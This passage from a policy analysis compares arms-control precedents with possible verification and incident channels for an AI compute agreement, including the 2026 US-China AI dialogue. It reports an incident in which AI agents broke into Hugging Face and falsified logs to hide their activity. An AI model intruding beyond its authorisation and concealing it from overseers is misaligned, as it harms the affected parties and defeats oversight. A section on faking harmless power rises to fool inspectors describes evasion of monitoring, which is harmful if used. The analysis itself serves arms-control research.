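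In states with an additional protocol, the IAEA can also ask to visit certain locations to resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's information, usually with 24 hours' notice. No other government has to accuse anyone, and the agency's staff decide whether the inconsistency justifies a visit. The protocol forbids the agency to check this information "mechanistically or systematically". Staff with the same discretion in an AI inspectorate could discard most false alarms before anyone travelled, but powerful states could press them to ignore real ones. The agreement could therefore require staff to give all members a written reason whenever they decided not to follow up an alarm on which two instruments agreed.

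## Regular diplomatic exchanges and incident notices

Inspectors need a contact on the other side to help clear up odd results before anyone travels. Under past arms control treaties, a consultative commission did this at meetings a few times a year, while a separate office sent notices between meetings. Governments can set up such contacts without any inspections, and the United States and China agreed on some for AI in September 2026.

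### What contacts add to inspection

The site with 20,000 H100s described earlier used less power in April while half of it was shut for eight days of maintenance. If its government had announced the shutdown in March, nobody would have needed to investigate the low reading, and a full-power reading during those eight days would have been a good reason to ask questions.

Meetings are for questions that governments cannot settle by notice, such as whether a rule covers a new type of chip. They also let a government drop a mistaken suspicion without having to retract an accusation in public.

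Officials who meet regularly also learn whom to call and how the other side normally behaves. If a ministry that usually answers in two days takes three weeks, they have reason to press it, though the same delay would mean little from a ministry that is always that slow.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, along with their first limits on strategic weapons. Neither side had inspectors, so each checked the other with satellites, radars and other national technical means. The two delegations met at least twice a year in Geneva and kept their discussions private. A 1978 State Department report to Congress describes how they handled the early cases.

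In 1973 the United States saw that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at several missile sites. New missile silos would have broken the freeze on launchers. The Soviet side said these were underground launch control posts. The Americans kept asking questions and watching the sites, and concluded from further intelligence that this was true. The two sides closed the matter in 1977.

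The next case involved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which forbade testing air-defence equipment against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system apparently tracking such missiles during test flights. When the Americans raised this at the commission, the Soviets denied any breach and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars for range safety. The tracking stopped soon afterwards, and in 1978 the two sides agreed to define forbidden tests more exactly. The Americans got what they wanted without a Soviet admission of guilt, and they might not have got it if they had raised the issue in public.

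The Soviet Union also complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while modernising them. The shelters kept out the weather and also blocked the view from above. The United States denied that it was hiding anything, but in 1977 it cut the size of the shelters by about half.

The commission was much less effective at handling a deliberate and expensive violation. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where the ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the breach only in 1989, after a change of leadership and policy in Moscow.

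In all these cases, each side could see for itself what the other was building or testing, and whether that changed after a complaint. A commission on AI compute would rarely have that advantage, so it would need results from inspectors and instruments to judge the answers it received.

### An ordinary year under New START

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year. Much of its work was technical. For example, it decided each year how many missile tests the two sides would exchange flight data on.

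The treaty's commission also dealt with disputes. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States had altered 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted. From 2018 Russia complained publicly that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without resolving this question. Data exchanges and notifications had continued throughout the dispute, although the two sides had suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. A commission can be useful even when it fails to settle a dispute, if the parties are willing to keep discussing it there.

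Most of the contact took place between meetings. In the twelve years to early 2023, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, about 40 a week. Each side told the other when, for example, a missile left a factory or a bomber moved to another base. These messages went between two permanently staffed offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

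The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American presidents used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks (2026). In 1987 the two governments agreed to create risk reduction centres, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used this system of links in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

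The leaders' hotline is for emergencies, so operators exchange test messages every hour to check that it works. The centres get much of their practice from real work. Staff who handle dozens of routine notices a week know the forms, the translations and the people on the next shift. They would also notice quickly if the other side stopped replying.

The United States and China have less of this practice, and China has sometimes cut contact when relations were bad. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Better equipment would not solve the difficulty the two countries have often had, which is getting someone to answer.

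### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, aimed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 to make these encounters safer. It forbids captains to simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine searchlights at those ships' bridges. Each side must warn shipping before dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead. The agreement does not limit how many ships each side has or where they may sail.

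After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés, and senior officers meet once a year to review the incidents. These reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting-down of a Korean airliner in 1983, when many other contacts had stopped. American naval officers credited the agreement with a sharp fall in dangerous encounters, although better relations in the early 1970s probably contributed.

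The agreement worked best at preventing incidents caused by recklessness or misunderstanding. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there. Rules about safe distances could not settle a dispute over rights of passage, so the two countries resolved it in a separate joint statement in 1989.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The naval reviews met all three conditions. They also brought together sailors who did the same job and had a personal interest in avoiding collisions. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a yearly meeting of the engineers who investigate incidents at AI companies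 and government safety institutes.

### The Vienna Document and the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, covers the armed forces of the countries in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Members exchange information on their forces every year. They must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if it involves at least 9,000 troops, and invite observers if it involves at least 13,000. The document goes further than the other measures described here because each member must also accept a few inspections a year.

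The Vienna Document's thresholds were easy to exploit. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just too few to require observers, while Western governments believed the true number was several times higher. States also don't have to give advance notice of exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved. If an AI agreement required notice at 1,000 chips, some projects would probably use 990 to avoid it.

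The Vienna Document also lets a member ask another about unusual military activity. The other member has 48 hours to explain, and if the answer doesn't satisfy the member that asked, that member can call a meeting. Ukraine used this procedure in April 2021 when Russian troops gathered near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting, and later that month it announced that the troops would return to their bases.

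As troops gathered again the following winter, Russia refused a Latvian inspection in January 2022, citing the pandemic. Ukraine asked for an explanation under the same procedure in February and then called a meeting, which Russia did not attend. The invasion began on 24 February. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information under the document.

Exchanging notices could not have stopped a government that had decided to invade, but War on the Rocks claims only that a departure from expected behaviour could give early warning. The evidence from Ukraine is ambiguous, because Russia ignored the procedure in both years and invaded only after the second refusal. Judging by April 2021, an observer might well have expected the troops to go home again. The refusals still helped Ukraine's supporters somewhat, by making it harder for Russia to present the build-up as an ordinary exercise.

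### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign ministry, its technology and industry ministries, its internet regulator and the Communist Party.

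Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the US-China meeting went badly because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two sides also had different goals. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

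Later in 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the newsletter aisafetychina counts as a result of the dialogue. The two countries then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years. President Trump and President Xi agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

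Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September. It was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted by Wallstreetcn (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

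| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "Established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the new channel | Communication about SI incidents | Communication about AI incidents |

President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This may be harmless, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American text in that sense could decide that a break-in by a present-day AI system did not count as an incident. A written definition would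 prevent this, but neither government has published one.

Neither government announced any verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks therefore classifies the arrangement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps meant to reduce misreading. Neither country would have to limit its AI work. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

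In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

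Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its rules on remote access to AI chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules. Xi nevertheless called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

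TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained which operations the leaders' unwritten understanding on human control of military AI covers, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to check because an inspector could not tell from examining chips whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

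The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, again within the trade consultations, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Holding the dialogue there gives it experienced negotiators and a regular timetable, but also exposes it to trade disputes. The US-China tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, China could suspend the AI talks as it has suspended military ones. American end-use visits in China have also stalled and resumed as the wider relationship worsened and improved.

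### What an incident notice would need

A government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

Even a company that wants to report an incident may not know that it was involved. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might have spent the week before that discovery investigating a suspected American attack while the US government truthfully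 denied knowing about it.

The first notice would therefore have to go out before anyone knew the cause. It could state what had happened, when, and which systems the incident affected, and mark everything else as unknown. Later messages could supply the missing details. This would work only if the receiving government accepted that the first account might be wrong and did not treat every correction as evidence of a lie.

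The September announcements did not define what counts as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several tests, and each would produce a different kind of channel.

| Event that requires a notice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission | Staff would get regular practice | Most cases might be trivial |
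| An accident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital | Few notices, all of them important | The warning comes after the damage |
| An incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure | The news would quickly reach both leaders | The channel might go unused for years |

A combination of these would be better than any one alone. Technical staff could exchange notices about unauthorised access every week or month, and pass serious cases to ministers or the two leaders. If the channel were only for disasters, a year of silence could mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody was reporting. A short monthly message, even one with nothing to report, would at least show that the channel was still staffed.

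The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster, offers a model for the wording of incident notices. It requires a government to report an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. Because the duty to report depends on the possible effect abroad, a government does not have to report every mishap at its power stations. An AI agreement could similarly require a notice when an AI system has reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country.

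**Staff.** Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to read a log, judge whether an AI system could have caused an intrusion, and reach someone with authority at any hour. A diplomat could pass on the message but might not be able to answer technical questions about it. The Geneva meeting suggests that the two governments should compare staff lists before the channel opens, so that engineers are not matched with protocol officers.

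**Protection of sensitive facts.** A useful warning might reveal how an AI system broke in, which could help the other side attack someone else. It might also identify a military network or a company's unreleased model. Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. The nuclear convention lets a government provide some information in confidence. An AI notice could likewise give enough detail to stop the intrusion, such as the network addresses involved, but leave out the method.

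**Proof that it was an accident.** Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised the problem of how one country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A notice alone cannot prove that an intrusion was accidental, since an attacker could send one as cover. It is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, and if it contains details the victim can check in its own records. An offer to shut down the responsible system immediately would be better still, because the victim could see whether the intrusion stopped.

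Such evidence would help with an intrusion, which leaves traces in the victim's own computers, but not if Washington suspected that a Chinese data centre was secretly training a banned model. China could deny it through the channel, but Washington could not check the denial without inspectors or instruments at the site. The dialogue IAPS proposes would include consultation and review after an incident. The two sides could then compare the first notice with what they later learned, and so find out how reliable each other's early reports usually are.

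### Groundwork or a substitute for limits

Supporters see such talks as preparation for something more demanding. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the most realistic first step was for the countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

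Some historical evidence supports this view. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act introduced voluntary notices of military manoeuvres in Europe. In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections of such activities on its territory, and a year later it accepted far more intrusive ones under the INF Treaty. The risk reduction centres opened in 1988, in time to carry the INF Treaty's notifications. But progress took more than a decade, and the change of Soviet leadership in 1985 probably contributed more than the earlier notices did.

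Sceptics argue that talks suit governments that want to appear responsible without giving anything up. Bessent presents the dialogue as compatible with American supremacy in AI, and neither country has offered to limit its training runs or chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". War on the Rocks, which broadly favours confidence-building, warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also fits the sceptical view, since it has lasted more than fifty years without leading to a limit on either navy. But it achieved the navies' only aim for it, which was to make collisions less likely.

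The channel would be worth having even if no limits followed, because an AI system could cause a dangerous misunderstanding with or without a treaty. It would be harmful if governments used it as a reason to put off the years of work that inspection methods will require. The value of the talks as groundwork will depend on whether they produce a shared definition of an incident, named offices in both countries, domestic reporting rules and regular test messages, all of which an inspection agreement could reuse. Without these, a second or third round of talks would leave the two countries little better prepared for verification than they were after Geneva.

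## How a baseline changes the reading of a crisis

During a crisis, a government can use an incident channel to ask its rival what is happening, but it may not believe the answer. Supporters of routine inspection hope a long record of ordinary results would help, because the government could compare the alarming event with years of readings from the same sites and see whether anything similar had happened before without a breach.

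The argument has four premises:

1. Repeated checks show how often an alarming sign appears while a party is complying.
2. Both sides accept the record of those checks.
3. Decision-makers consult the record when they are under pressure.
4. The inspected party cannot cheaply shape the record.

If all four hold, governments should mistake fewer innocent events for hostile ones, and real breaches should stand out more. A record that nobody consults does little harm, but one shaped by the inspected party could leave governments worse off than having no record, because they would trust it.

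### A rise in power use during a standoff

Suppose two navies are in a standoff when power use at a declared data centre jumps. The operator gave no notice and has not explained the rise. The rival government wants to know whether the site has started a banned training run.

The numbers here are invented. Before the rise, the government's analysts thought there was a 2 per cent chance of a breach at this site this month. They think a breach would cause a rise like this 60 per cent of the time. They still need to know how often such a rise happens in a month when the site is complying, which inspectors could work out from their record of normal levels and variation.

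Imagine 1,000 months like this one. On the analysts' figures, 20 would contain a breach, and 12 of those would show the rise. If rises also occur in 20 per cent of compliant months, the other 980 months would produce 196 innocent rises. Only 12 of the 208 rises, about 6 per cent, would then come from a breach. If rises occur in just 1 per cent of compliant months, there would be about 10 innocent ones, and the chance of a breach would be about 55 per cent. Writing r for the share of compliant months with a rise:

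chance of a breach = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × r)

At 6 per cent, a government would probably ask a question and wait for the answer. At 55 per cent, it would want inspectors at the site quickly and might begin to plan for something worse.

Without a record, each side supplies its own value of r. The inspected government may put it at 20 per cent because it has seen many harmless surges, while its rival, which has never seen inside the building, guesses 1 per cent. The inspected government would then think a breach unlikely and its rival would think one more likely than not, although they agree on everything else and neither is lying. A shared record would remove this cause of disagreement.

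It would not remove the others. The table also includes a more suspicious government that put the chance of a breach at 10 per cent before the rise.

| Compliant months with such a rise | Chance of a breach, starting from 2% | Chance of a breach, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 25% |
| 5% | 20% | 57% |
| 1% | 55% | 87% |

Years of compliant behaviour also cannot show how often a breach would cause a rise, so inspectors would have to estimate the 60 per cent figure from tests. If a careful cheat could reduce that figure to 20 per cent, the 55 per cent in the table would fall to 29 per cent.

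The rate of innocent rises, which does come from the record, is also uncertain when such rises are rare. A country with 60 sites produces 720 monthly records a year. If seven of them showed an innocent rise, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2 per cent, which puts the chance that a rise reflects a breach between about 38 and 75 per cent.

A harder problem is that nearly all the readings would come from quiet months, while a government in a standoff has innocent reasons to use more computing, such as analysing satellite images. If rises occurred in 1 per cent of compliant quiet months but 10 per cent of compliant months during standoffs, a rise during a standoff would indicate about an 11 per cent chance of a breach, not the 55 per cent implied by the quiet-month rate. Inspectors could learn the higher rate only from earlier standoffs, and there may have been none. A breach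 may also be more likely during a standoff, which would raise the 11 per cent figure.

When innocent rises are common, the two benefits in the argument conflict. In the 20 per cent case, a government that dismissed all 208 rises would avoid overreacting to the 196 innocent ones, but it would also dismiss 12 breaches.

### A yearly exercise with new features

The closest historical equivalent to such a baseline is a military exercise that a rival watches every year. In the annual Able Archer exercise, NATO headquarters rehearsed requesting permission to use nuclear weapons and then ordering their use. The 1983 exercise came at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American nuclear missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

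Many writers have claimed that Soviet leaders believed the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. The claim comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence (KGB) officer who was secretly working for Britain. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Miles checks this claim against archives from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and finds little sign of alarm.

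Warsaw Pact intelligence services had watched Able Archer in 1980 and 1981 and understood its purpose. In September 1983 East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader that the exercise would go much as in previous years. The East German military knew the script beforehand, including the move to nuclear weapons. Its staff wrote that the script reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence later gave Able Archer barely more than a page of its report. If Miles is right, familiarity with earlier exercises served as a baseline that helped these services recognise the 1983 exercise as routine.

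The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones, however. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes a British report of March 1984 that describes substantial changes to the procedures and message formats. The imaginary forces had begun earlier exercises on full alert, but in 1983 messages sent before the exercise moved them to full alert in stages, as might happen before a real war. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, adds that commanders practised moving to an alternate headquarters. The wider series of exercises that ended with Able Archer also included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

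Other changes should have been reassuring. According to NATO's summary, which Jones reproduces, there was less simulated use of nuclear weapons than in previous years. Miles reports that American officials kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

An observer with good records of earlier exercises would notice changes in a new one more easily than a newcomer would. A baseline can therefore make the familiar parts of an event less alarming and the new parts more alarming, even when the new parts are innocent. This would happen often at data centres, because operators regularly change their chips and software.

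Some Soviet forces did respond. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published a 1990 report by a board that advised the US president on intelligence. The report lists more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from stores to delivery units, and a halt to all other flights from 4 to 10 November. The board called the military reaction "unparalleled in scale" and thought Soviet commanders may have been seriously worried.

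Miles disagrees. He says the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, exactly when the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons and could have concealed a real attack. The board says the flight ban ended a day later, which weakens his point unless the two dates refer to different measures.

The start of the ban is also difficult to explain. The British report dates the exercise to 2–11 November, but American military records give 7–11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, corrects a later article that used the same dates as the British report. If the American records are right, the flights stopped three days before the exercise began. Miles adds that officers at some missile sites heard that the alert was for the national holiday on 7 November. An analyst who knew what Soviet forces had done in the same week in earlier years could have judged how much of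 the reaction the holiday explained.

Both sides cite General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), he says that nuclear forces, including his own, went on combat alert and that the chief of the general staff constantly monitored the exercise. Both statements can be true, since a commander may believe he is watching an exercise and still prepare in case he is wrong.

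The evidence that the Soviets stayed calm is strongest for their top leaders. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, held an emergency meeting after the airliner was lost, but it discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer. Even the National Security Archive, which argues that the danger was real, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov complained in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. A confidential article in the general staff's journal made the same complaint in February 1984, which makes it less likely that his was only propaganda. Familiarity probably helped Warsaw Pact staffs recognise the exercise, but some forces still took unusual precautions.

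### Records that only one side keeps

The Warsaw Pact monitored Able Archer in secret. It had a well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters, and Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on the network that would carry a nuclear release order. The Pact could trust this evidence because its own people had gathered it. But NATO did not know how well its opponent understood the exercise, so it could not take that understanding into account when interpreting the Soviet alert.

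The KGB was also compiling signs of a coming nuclear attack, in a project known as RYaN. The signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings and officials leaving dinners all at once. An observer can tell that a car park is unusually full only by knowing how full it normally is. According to Miles, the list of 292 signs was not final until 1986. Gordievsky recalled that KGB posts abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. A file collected in this way would contain many alarms but few records of ordinary days to compare them with. Inspectors under an AI agreement would record ordinary results too, so their visits and meter readings would provide a baseline.

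American analysts had better records of how Soviet forces normally behaved, but they still disagreed about what a departure from that pattern meant. An official estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the advisory board called that estimate overconfident. Two rival governments might find it even harder to agree on what such a departure means than analysts within one government did.

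An AI agreement could give both sides a set of reports that they had signed at the time, which nobody had in 1983. Signatures might prevent a dispute over the meter readings, but the governments could still argue over which earlier months to compare them with. They could settle this in advance, for example by agreeing to analyse months of military tension separately. A government with something to hide would find it harder to object to the method in a crisis if it had accepted it in quiet years. The record should also depend as little as possible on unverified declarations, because Western governments had little trust in the troop numbers Russia declared under the Vienna Document.

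Each side would need its own complete copy of the joint inspection record. The National Security Archive reports that in 2025 the State Department republished an official history without 15 pages about Able Archer that it had included in 2021. The department said it did not have to notify the public. If one government could remove pages from the inspection record in the same way, the other would have good reason to stop trusting the record.

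### A warning that did not reach the radar crew

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at a Russian radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. The rocket's altitude and distance closely matched those of the Trident II, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Russian nuclear forces went on alert, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command.

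Norway had announced the launch a month earlier. The Atomic Heritage Foundation explains that the message never reached Russian officials or the radar crews, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. A crew that had seen it would have expected a rocket from that part of Norway.

It is less clear why the alarm ended without a Russian launch. There was no serious tension between the United States and Russia that month, so Yeltsin and his advisers may already have thought an attack very unlikely. In the data centre example, that belief would correspond to the 2 per cent that analysts started from, not to the inspection record.

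Two officers in 1983 also had to judge an alarm with little help. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, immediately dismissed the report as false, and his superiors accepted his judgment. During Able Archer, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw that Soviet forces were on alert and chose not to raise the alert level of American forces. The 1990 board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The US Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt in Soviet flights until a week after it began. Washington could compare the Soviet reaction with those of earlier years, as the board later did, but Perroots had no such analysis when he decided.

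Governments would usually have longer to judge an alarm from a data centre. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 20,000 H100s would need about 35 hours to reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling. That leaves time to look up old readings and probably to query the operator. But leaders in a military standoff may have to make other decisions within minutes, and a frightening report about a data centre could influence those decisions before anyone had checked it.

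The report might also be false. War on the Rocks recounts that Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026, during an American military operation against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had generated and that turned out to be false. If a similar report claimed that a data centre had switched all its chips to military work, authenticated meter readings might quickly contradict it.

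To be useful in these conditions, the record has to be short and already available to the people who need it. Each alert sent to a duty officer could include a line such as "rises of this size occurred in 7 of the last 720 site-months, and inspectors explained all of them". Notices of planned maintenance should go directly to the staff who watch the meters as well as to the foreign ministry. The two governments could test the arrangement by sending an unannounced notice and checking whether it reached the people on duty.

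### Exercises that hid a war

In 1973 Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. The two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. From May to August Egypt held military exercises near the canal, and each time Israel prepared for battle. When no attack came, Israel gradually became less vigilant, according to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026).

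Egypt began another exercise on 1 October. Its call-up of reservists worried Israel, but on 4 October Egypt started sending reservists home and granting leave. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked. Israel had only a few hours to call up its own reserves, which took days even in an emergency, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* recounts.

Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, says Egypt repeated the manoeuvres deliberately, so that Israel would keep going on alert until it became used to them, and so that Egypt could see how quickly Israel responded. Israeli scholars have debated how much of this deception Egypt planned from the start and how much it claimed afterwards. But repeated exercises could have misled Israel even if Egypt had not planned them for that purpose.

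The number of exercises that had passed without an attack should not have reassured anyone very much. By the formula used earlier for clean inspections, even ten such exercises in a row would be consistent with a chance of about one in four that the next would be an attack. The formula also assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the observer, but Egypt could choose when to end the pattern.

The details of the Egyptian exercise might have been more informative. On 5 October Israeli lookouts reported that the Egyptians were raising their sand ramparts every day and preparing places to launch rubber boats into the canal. Israeli intelligence attributed this to the exercise, but General Albert Mendler, who commanded the only armoured division in Sinai, thought it looked like war, according to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*. A good baseline would have included what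 happened along the canal during each earlier exercise, so analysts could check whether the Egyptians had prepared to launch boats before.

Soviet forces had also used an exercise as cover before they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gordievsky claimed that Moscow feared a NATO exercise in 1983 because of this kind of practice. Knowing that an exercise can hide preparations for an attack would have been useful to Israel in 1973. An exercise is ambiguous evidence because a government planning an attack has a good reason to hold one.

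**The cost of deception at a data centre.** An operator that planned a banned training run could first produce harmless rises in power use. Switching on 2,000 idle chips for two days would use an extra two megawatts and cost about $9,600, assuming an electricity price of $100 a megawatt-hour. Five such episodes over two years would cost less than $50,000 and produce a rise in about one month in five. In the earlier example, that would cut the apparent chance of a breach from 55 per cent to 6 per cent. The deception would be cheap compared with the banned run itself, which would use about $1.4 million of computing at $2 an hour for each H100.

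Inspectors could make this harder by checking the explanation for every rise and counting explained and unexplained rises separately. Even if all five episodes turned out to be genuine equipment tests, the next rise would still need its own explanation. Israel could have used the same rule, since the earlier exercises had all been genuine.

Inspectors could also record details that are harder to imitate than total power use, such as the power cycle and network traffic of a training run. A convincing imitation would use many chips and might itself need approval. If a site's power use used to rise once every few years but suddenly rose several times in a year, inspectors should treat the change as an anomaly.

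This would give inspectors more work, but automated first checks would help them keep investigating each case when they were tired of finding nothing.

### Leaders who see what they expect

A good record may not change leaders' minds. Robert Jervis argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and the person is confident. A leader who thinks a rival is hostile could read twenty years of clean inspections as proof that the rival is good at hiding violations.

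Jervis draws partly on an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colours, such as red spades. They took longer to identify these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

Jervis does not think it is always irrational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a few awkward results should not overturn a well-supported one. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but in Jervis's view both fitted each new German action to what they already believed. In the data centre example, governments that started from estimates of 2 and 10 per cent could likewise apply the same formula correctly and still disagree.

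The historian Uri Bar-Joseph blames Israel's surprise at the October 1973 attack on its leaders' certainty that they would have at least 48 hours' warning, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. On the day before the attack, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the agency's reports did not know this. Years of successful monitoring could similarly lead governments to believe that no breach of an AI agreement could begin without setting off an alarm.

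The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence services and leaders may also pay attention to different signs. After Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. In their estimate six months later, intelligence analysts saw no such fear. An inspection record might therefore persuade analysts but have little effect on a president who relies on a speech, a conversation or a letter.

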